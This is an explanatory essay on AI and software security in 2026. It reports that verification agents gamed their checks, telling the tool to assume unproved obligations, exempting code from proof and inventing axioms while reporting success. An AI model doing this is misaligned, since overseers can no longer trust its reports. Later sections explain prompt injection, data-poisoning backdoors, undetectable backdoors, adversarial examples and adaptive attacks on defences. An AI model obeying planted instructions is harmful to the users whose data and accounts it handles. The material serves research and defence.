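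Some companies are treating the threat as serious. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, moved its upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027 because of "new information". American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031. The recommended replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve quickly, though that belief is also unproved. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic announced a method that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, though for now the threat is largely hypothetical.

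The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An AI lab should worry about any weights it sends between data centres, since a spy who recorded the traffic could wait for a better way to decrypt it. A terrorist group is unlikely to have tapped those cables, but it could use a published method against poorly maintained systems, as the hackers linked to Hezbollah did with known flaws.

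### What AI does to the cost of proof

At seL4's rate of half a working day per line, verifying a billion lines of code would take more than two million person-years. Later changes add more work. One change to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke rules that much of the proof relied on. Until recently, the work required restricted full verification to small programs that rarely change.

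AI has greatly reduced the work of proving software correct. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the proof-oriented language F*, says that automated proof had few real successes until late 2025, when new models made it "largely" a reality. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) reported that a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers had proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of seL4 theorems.

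By July, Kan, Kan and Ertel had gone much further with Claude Code. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), they used it on Iris, a Rocq library for proving facts about programs in which several processes share memory. A single proof can take an expert days. If a proof failed, the agent received Rocq's error messages and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the library's core without an expert's help. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in sets that were mostly easier.

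This is an impressive result, but people had already stated the theorems in a useful order and published proofs of them, some of which the agent may have seen in training. Someone verifying a new program also has to decide which theorems to prove, and Kan and colleagues did not test this.

Other projects started with less. Philipp's agents produced about 76,000 lines of mostly verified code, including encryption methods and internet protocols. For one encryption method, a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write and verify a comparable program, while supervising the agents took about six hours. Philipp estimates from this single comparison that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. For most of the programs, including all the internet protocols, the agents proved only that the code would not crash or misuse memory, which is much less than the seL4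 developers proved. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports full functional verification of a cryptographic library, without changes to its working code, in 11.4 hours for about $467 in model fees. That project started with existing specifications.

Agents may also try to pass the check without doing the proof. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it added instructions that made the tool assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, it began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. An early version of the system for cryptographic libraries reported that it had finished 97% of one library, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented. The developers had relied on instructions not to cheat, which they replaced with automatic checks. Kan and colleagues likewise blocked any edit that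 introduced an unproved assumption. These tricks are fairly easy to catch because a program can search a proof for its assumptions.

A specification that is wrong in a plausible way is harder to catch. If an agent misreads a standard and writes both the specification and the program, the two will agree and the proof will succeed. One of Philipp's encryption programs worked for the smallest version of the method but not for the larger ones. The proofs did not reveal the error; only the standard test examples for the larger versions did. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that AI labs and several start-ups now hope to verify the world's software, but that someone must first write down how each application should behave.

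Sometimes the specification takes almost no work to write. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes how AI models translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. Nobody had to define "correct" for each statement, because a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken people two and a half years of work. The models did 97% of the task on their own, and people spent about two days on six very difficult statements. The same approach could help move old programs into safer languages, although a faithful translation would also preserve the original's design mistakes.

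Companies already use verified code where mistakes would be serious. According to Lean (2026), Amazon uses a verified program to add the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in shared statistics, and the program runs more than twice as fast as a common alternative. Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library in Rust and verifying the code as its engineers wrote it. It would make sense for an AI lab to start with the software that controls access to the weights. The HACMS engineers showed that a small verified core can confine a lot of ordinary code, so the lab would not need to verify all billion lines.

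### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want to extend these methods to the behaviour of AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader family of approaches with three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that world model.

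For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows when the AI opens or closes a switch, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. The verifier would then have to show that no sequence of the AI's actions could overload a line, or at least that the probability of an overload was below some limit.

The main objection is that such a proof applies only to a model of the world. Böhme quotes Herley and van Oorschot, who wrote that there is "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving that a real system can withstand all attacks. The grid's model might leave out a hacker who feeds the AI false readings, just as seL4's model left out processor timing. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to be complete, because it can be deliberately pessimistic where knowledge is lacking. For example, it could allow any sensor to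 give any reading. The proof would then cover this hacker, but there may be no way to run a grid safely if any of its sensors might be wrong.

The proposal is therefore more promising for a power grid than for a general chatbot, because engineers know the grid's physics and can list its dangerous states. Nobody can write an exact specification of a harmless answer, since the same chemistry lesson may help a student or a bomb-maker. Verified software could still ensure that a chatbot reaches the outside world only through one monitored channel, as it did for the helicopter's camera, but people would have to decide which answers to let through.

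## Will AI find and fix all the bugs in large programs?

Hardly any software in daily use comes with a proof, so its makers protect it mainly by finding and fixing bugs. In 2026 AI made bugs much easier to find, and the makers of the Firefox browser predicted that defenders would eventually find them all.

### How a bug becomes an exploit

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien treats a program as an attempt to make a general-purpose computer imitate a simpler machine the programmer has in mind. The intended machine has a limited set of states, such as "waiting for a password", but the real computer can be in vastly more because its memory can hold any combination of bits. Some of these extra states are harmless steps between intended states. Dullien calls the rest weird states, and many bugs are dangerous because they let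 an attacker put the computer into one.

The program doesn't detect the problem and keeps applying its usual operations to data that no longer make sense. Each new input from the attacker changes the data further. The attacker's inputs now work like instructions for an unintended computer, which researchers call a weird machine. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) credits the term to Sergey Bratus. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this machine that breaks a security rule.

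Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password receives its secret, and the server then deletes the pair. An attacker should have no better way to get a secret than guessing its password, which is one of about four billion numbers. Dullien lets the attacker flip one bit of the server's memory, as Rowhammer might, and compares two versions of the program.

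One version links its records in a chain. Each record fills three neighbouring memory cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker stores several pairs of their own, arranged so that the victim's record sits right after one of theirs.
2. The attacker flips a bit in one address, which makes it point one cell too far. The server now misreads the attacker's neighbouring record. It takes the attacker's secret for a password, and the victim's password for the address of the next record.
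3. The attacker sends their own secret as if it were a password. The server finds a match and deletes the record, which involves writing a new address into the record's last cell. That cell really holds the victim's password.
4. The attacker can work out which address the server wrote, and in Dullien's example it is 12. They send 12 as the password and receive the victim's secret.

After the bit flip, the attacker sends only ordinary requests, and the server's own code does the damage.

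The other version keeps the pairs in a fixed row of slots and searches the row from the start each time, so it has no addresses to corrupt. A flipped bit can change a password or a secret, but the server still treats passwords as passwords and secrets as secrets. Dullien proves that an attacker could get the same benefit without the flip by sending at most 10,000 extra requests, so the flip is practically useless. However, this version is slower, because the server may have to search all 5,000 slots to answer one request.

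The same fault can therefore be disastrous in one program and harmless in another that does the same job. Dullien thinks that most programs are exploitable if an attacker has enough time to prepare, and that complexity helps attackers by giving them more operations to build with. Experts have often misjudged whether a fault is exploitable. He mentions memory errors in the Apache web server and the Sendmail email program that many experts considered harmless until somebody exploited them.

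### Why large programs keep producing bugs

Suppose a program has ten million lines of code and one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines, or 100 flaws in total. If its developers have a 99% chance of removing each flaw, independently of the others, one flaw remains on average, and the chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, they would need about a 99.95% chance of removing each flaw.

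Flaws don't escape detection independently, because a tool that cannot recognise one kind of mistake will probably miss every instance of it. In an extreme case, there might be a 99% chance that no flaws remain and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The average is still one, but the program is much more likely to be free of flaws than if each escaped independently, and if any remain, all 100 do.

Developers also keep adding code. If they write another million lines a year with the same density of flaws, they add ten flaws a year. If they again remove 99% of them, there is about a 10% chance each year that at least one new flaw survives.

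Fixes can cause problems too. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, said that trivial fixes may have a low chance of causing problems, but "low chance is still not zero chance" (Kundu, *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*). If one fix in a hundred introduced a new flaw, 1,000 fixes would introduce ten.

Some faults come from the way parts of a system interact. A program with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. In November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed across 74 countries for more than a day. According to NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*, a fault from an earlier network upgrade surfaced only after a later change. Security flaws can stay hidden in the same way, although this fault was not one.

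Removing code helps with all of these problems. Linux developers are dropping support for some old hardware because hardly anyone uses it and it attracts many security reports, according to *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* in Tom's Hardware.

One surviving flaw may also not be enough for an attack. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually needs one bug to take over the process and another to escape the sandbox. If the website's process and the sandbox each independently had a 63% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that both did would be about 40%.

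### The cost of finding the next bug

Fuzzing finds the easy bugs quickly and then slows down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines would halve the time needed to find the same bugs again. But within a fixed time, each doubling would add about the same small number of new bugs, so finding each further bug would take exponentially more machines. They calculated the effect of extra machines from the recorded times and assumed that coordinating the machines took no work, so even more machines would be needed in practice.

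To see why this might happen, suppose one input in a million triggers the first bug, one in two million the second, and one in four million the third. The fuzzer then has to try about twice as many inputs for each new bug as for the one before.

This helps defenders who search first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzer has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so Google runs it on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on five million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

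However, the estimate applies only to attackers who use the same method. A person or an AI model reading the code can notice a mistake that random inputs would almost never trigger, as happened with FFmpeg. Bugs that were very hard to find with a fuzzer may be easy to find by reading the code.

### What AI found in 2026

Early in the year, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs. The search led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious, and 90 lesser bugs, according to Maruccia's *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs*. In April, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Mozilla* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, which normally means a website could exploit them. Some of the bugs had been in the code for more than 15 years.

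The new model was clearly better, but these two numbers don't measure how much better, because the first search focused on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages, and Mozilla had since improved how it used the models. Its system prompts a model to look for a vulnerability in a particular file and lets it write and run its own tests on a special version of Firefox. If a test makes that version crash, it has probably found a real memory error. A second model then checks the results before a human looks at them. Mozilla says the system produces almost no false alarms. Earlier AI-generated bug reports were often worthless, and projects such as curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to discourage or ban them.

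Other companies also found far more flaws than before. Google fixed 433 in a Chrome update in July, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309. In November, Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

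*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published across the industry in 2026 by 13 November, compared with 49,972 in all of 2025. FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast about 59,000 for 2026 in February and raised its forecast to 66,000 in June.

Some of the increase comes from better record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that two organisations that catalogue flaws expanded their work and added old ones. But cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing them, so the total leaves out many that AI has found.

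### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In July, Business Standard reported that the list showed no increase in exploitation, and a security researcher at Trend Micro dismissed the "doom and gloom prophets". KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 172 additions to the list from January to July, compared with 152 in the same months of 2025. Most of the increase came later, with 152 additions from August to 27 November, compared with 72 a year earlier.

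Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers also found an increase, from an average of 10.5 newly exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August alone. The researchers think most of the growth came from already disclosed flaws, possibly because attackers use AI to study patches (updates that fix flaws).

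In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either AI is not yet good enough to find important new flaws, or attackers are using it to find them and keeping them secret. He considers the second less likely. But the Firefox results show that AI can find important new flaws, so a better explanation may be that defenders had the best models first and fixed many flaws before attackers found them.

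Attackers still use a tiny fraction of published flaws. Google's researchers estimate the share at 0.23% for flaws disclosed in 2026, while the security company VulnCheck counts 1,363 out of 100,000, or about 1.4%. Most organisations therefore need to know which flaws attackers will choose, but don't need to fix all 100,000 urgently.

They also have less time to respond. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future told Bloomberg that attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a vulnerability in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. In one case, an AI agent run by the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of the flaw being published, and five more groups did so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

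### When the fix causes the failure

A company may break its own systems if it installs a patch immediately, but may be hacked in the meantime if it spends a week testing first. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told The Business Times that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that these patches change components everything else depends on.

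In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA within about a week. The FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner said organisations seemed to be rushing to fix vulnerabilities and sometimes installing several updates at once.

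The evidence linking the recent outages to software patches is mixed, and it is strongest for the NSA. HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems, including some at the NSA, had not restarted properly after patches for flaws in PHP, a language that powers many websites. Apple blamed an internal update but didn't say what it was for. Microsoft blamed a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and the FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites. Clayton also told Congress that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related.

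A single faulty update can do this much damage, with or without AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Global chaos* (2024) reported that in July 2024, one update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and taking banks offline. Such an outage harms customers as much as sabotage would, and this one was probably larger than any a terrorist group could have expected to cause.

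### Are the bugs running out?

Mozilla wrote in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could now find them all. It argued that attackers used to have an advantage because a skilled person could spend months looking for a single bug that automated tools would miss. If machines can find everything people can, this advantage disappears. Mozilla had not seen any kind of vulnerability that people could find but Mythos Preview could not.

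The model also had not found any bug that the best human researchers couldn't have found. Mozilla concludes that future models probably won't discover entirely new kinds of flaw, since people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could understand it. The model's results are weak evidence for this conclusion, because they would not include flaws that today's models cannot find. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs might then become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

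AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* agrees that the number of bugs is finite but argues that we are nowhere near finding them all, because each better tool finds flaws that earlier tools could not. It notes that a decade of continuous automated analysis has not found all the bugs in heavily studied software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. AISLE sells bug-finding services, so it has an interest in this being true, just as Mozilla has an interest in making Firefox look secure.

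Each version of Firefox has a finite number of bugs, but it is disputed whether developers can find them before the code changes. A lasting fall in new discoveries would support Mozilla's view that they can, but there was no clear sign of one by November. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla had released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

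That is fewer than the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, but the figures are hard to compare. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now releases new versions more often and publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them.

A fall might also mean only that one tool had reached its limit or that people had stopped looking. A better test is to try a different tool on software that developers have already searched thoroughly. After Mozilla had spent months scanning Firefox with other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more unknown vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This fits AISLE's prediction, although 81 is far fewer than 271.

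Evidence from Linux gives some support to Mozilla's view. In November, Torvalds passed on a report that developers of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, were fixing bugs faster than new ones were being reported. He thought the situation might be starting to improve, but that most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*.

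Mozilla could well be right about old code that changes little. A browser that changes every week is more likely to always have a small number of flaws, as developers fix old ones and accidentally add new ones.

### Who gains from cheap discovery?

Companies gain the most when they search their own code first. Google's own staff and tools found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in Chrome's July update. Torvalds has complained about "enormous duplication" in reports about Linux because different people find the same bugs with the same AI tools. The duplication wastes developers' time, but it suggests that a company can use a widely available model to remove many of the flaws attackers would find with it. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

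Many software maintainers cannot fix all the bugs that AI finds. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the bugs that Mythos found, but much of the internet depends on free software that a few volunteers maintain. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, warns in Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that many of these volunteers have neither access to the best models nor time to act on the results.

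Fixing a bug can help attackers. When a developer releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who still has the old version. This used to take considerable skill and speed. AI agents can now compare the code, write an exploit and test it, according to Google research described in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, can exploit some flaws that stronger models found and Mozilla has since fixed. So an attacker may only need a model that can understand the patch, even if that model couldn't have discovered the flaw.

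Mozilla has responded by releasing updates every week and keeping some of its tests secret until the fix is out, since a test for a bug can reveal how to trigger it. It also plans to release fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times. Attackers might then learn from a patch how to take over a website's process, but they would still have to find their own way out of the sandbox.

None of this protects people who never install updates. The oldest flaws that CISA added to its list in 2026 date from 2008. Attackers learn more about such systems from every patch. Old equipment may have no patches because its maker has stopped supporting it or gone out of business.

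AI companies also depend on software that needs frequent updates. Google's researchers counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software between January and August 2026. Of these, 212 were in programs that run models and answer users' requests, and some could let an attacker copy a model's weights. Attackers are known to have exploited only a handful of the 1,500.

A terrorist group would probably gain more from studying patches than from searching for zero-days. The hackers linked to Hezbollah already relied on known flaws, and a capable model would make a similar campaign easier. Such hackers would have a better chance against a server that an AI lab forgot to update than against the latest version of Firefox on a researcher's laptop.

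## Why is a trained model harder to secure than ordinary code?

A developer who learns of a flaw in ordinary software, such as the one in FFmpeg, can usually find the faulty lines and change them. A language model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody chose individually, so there are no such lines to change. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds, and engineers could in principle verify it as they verified seL4, but the proof would only show that the computer did the arithmetic correctly.

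If a model gives a dangerous answer, its developers cannot trace it to a single number in the model, because each number contributes to many answers. They can train the model on examples of better answers, but this changes many numbers at once and may alter its other behaviour. A differently worded question might also bring the dangerous answer back. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so testing covers almost none of them.

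Proving that a model responds harmlessly to every possible input would require an exact definition of a harmless answer. Nobody can write one, so even a model's developers may disagree about whether a particular output is a flaw.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model will follow them. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting a visitor's input into the command "find the customer named ...". A visitor can type a name followed by a second command, and the database will carry out both.

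This problem has a structural fix, called a parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever goes there as a name, even if it looks like a command.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that language models, unlike SQL databases, have no way to guarantee that input is treated only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that a model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark part of the sequence as data, which makes attacks harder, but the marks are also tokens, and the model has only learned from examples how to respond to them. He therefore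 thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was, and that developers should reduce its likelihood and limit its effects. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to look up a museum's opening hours and email them to her brother. The museum's web page lists the hours, but a prankster has added a line in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to write like pirates. The agent's software fetches the page and places all of its text, including the invisible line, after the woman's request. In the model's training data, text in a particular style often followed a request for that style, so the model may email her brother the opening hours in pirate speech.

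The model followed a stranger's request as if it came from the woman, without anyone breaking into a computer. If the stranger had used the hidden line to ask for copies of her recent emails, and the agent could read and send email, the same mistake could have exposed them.

Such pages already exist. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google searched an archive of public web pages and found pranks, such as an instruction to "tweet like a bird", as well as attempts to steal passwords or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but the attack takes so little skill or money that even the weakest attackers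 on RAND's scale can try it.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant text that a model will train on. This is called data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

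*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. If the backdoor worked, the model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

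The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only about 1.6 of every million of their training tokens. But larger models also learn more from each example, and the clean text probably does little to counteract the poison because it never contains the trigger.

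The researchers found the same pattern when they added poisoned examples at a later stage of training, to make a model comply with harmful requests followed by the trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but an attacker also has to get them into a developer's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect. It is unclear how useful such an attack would be. The leading models contain far more than 13 billion numbers, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened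 the backdoor. They also studied only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish when somebody types a secret phrase, which would gain a terrorist group little. A backdoor that made a coding agent sabotage particular customers might need many more documents.

Developers can screen their data, but they have to detect poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. Thiergart and colleagues would require the most heavily protected labs to isolate all outside data until software and people had checked it, but they admit that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

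### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A company that cannot keep poison out may also be unable to find the backdoor afterwards. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases it is not feasible to detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can change a few tiny details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

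They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) They prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine.

The first method applies to any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check that reverses the classifier's answer if small details in the application contain a valid signature. If nobody can forge the signatures, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the tampered classifier and the original disagree. Someone who could inspect the classifier's internals might still notice the hidden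 check.

The second result holds even if the bank has the complete classifier and all of its training data. It covers only a few simple training methods, including one called random Fourier features, and small networks with a single hidden layer. These methods start by drawing random numbers. The company replaces these with numbers that look random but contain the backdoor, and otherwise follows the training procedure exactly. To detect the replacement, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

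Both results therefore depend on unproved assumptions, as most cryptography does. They also concern classifiers whose training the attacker controls, so they don't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model by publishing web pages.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think poisoning is a weaker method. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which show it when to behave normally and when to misbehave. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model won't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that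 a defender could not reconstruct.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. If the attacker has never used the backdoor, the defender may have no examples and may not know there is a backdoor to look for. Kaneko's result also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, the result suggests that an insider who can change the weights or the random numbers has options that an outsider with a website lacks.

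Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, although producing the proof takes far more computation than the training. Retraining the classifier a little may not help, because the signature-based backdoor they describe can survive it.

### Adversarial examples

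An attacker can make a model give a wrong output without tampering with the model itself, by making a tiny, often imperceptible change to its input. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

A very simple image classifier might take pictures with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive. If a photograph of a cat gets a total of 0.5, an attacker who knows the multipliers can darken every pixel with a positive multiplier by 0.01 and brighten every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.5. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier no longer labels it "cat".

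A limit on what an attacker can do to this classifier is easy to prove. If no pixel changes by more than 0.004, the total can fall by at most 0.4, so the answer will still be "cat". The proof covers every change up to that size, but only for this one photograph.

Proofs about real networks are much harder. A typical network contains many units that pass on a positive number unchanged but turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two modes, so 1,000 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of modes. A checker can handle this if the network is small, or if the permitted change to the input is so small that most units stay in the same mode. Quicker methods calculate a range for each unit's output, but the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful. Another approach adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most common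 answer. This can work for larger models, but only against changes that are small compared with the noise.

Undetectable backdoors also make a model's robustness hard to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if someone can plant one in a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the backdoored classifier will look exactly like a robust one, even though an attacker can fool it on every input. An efficient checker that never approved a vulnerable classifier would therefore have to reject nearly all the robust ones from the same training method. Developers would need a training method that produces evidence of robustness along with the model.

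For language models, such proofs would mostly cover the wrong changes to the input. A proof might show that a model gives the same answer if someone replaces up to three words with synonyms. But the prankster on the museum's page added a whole sentence, and people reasonably expect a model to respond to new sentences. To rule out prompt injection, a proof would need a specification of which sentences should change the model's behaviour and which shouldn't, and we don't have one.

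### Training models to resist

Developers can show a model many examples of prompt injection during training and reward it for ignoring them. They can also add a filter, usually a smaller model that looks for suspicious text. Both do well against attacks that resemble the examples, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for an attack that is unlike them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people, and got past most of the defences over 90% of the time. SecAlign, a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks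 but 96% of the adapted ones. For a decade, new defences against adversarial examples had likewise regularly failed against variations on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it easier to exploit. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) asked SecAlign and the model it was built from to summarise a set of work emails. The emails invited the assistant to send a reply, which the user had not authorised. The original model sent one about half the time, and SecAlign more than 85% of the time. SecAlign may have learned to resist the usual wording of an attack without learning to check what its user had allowed. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same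 prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

The leading models have nevertheless become much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker usually can't.

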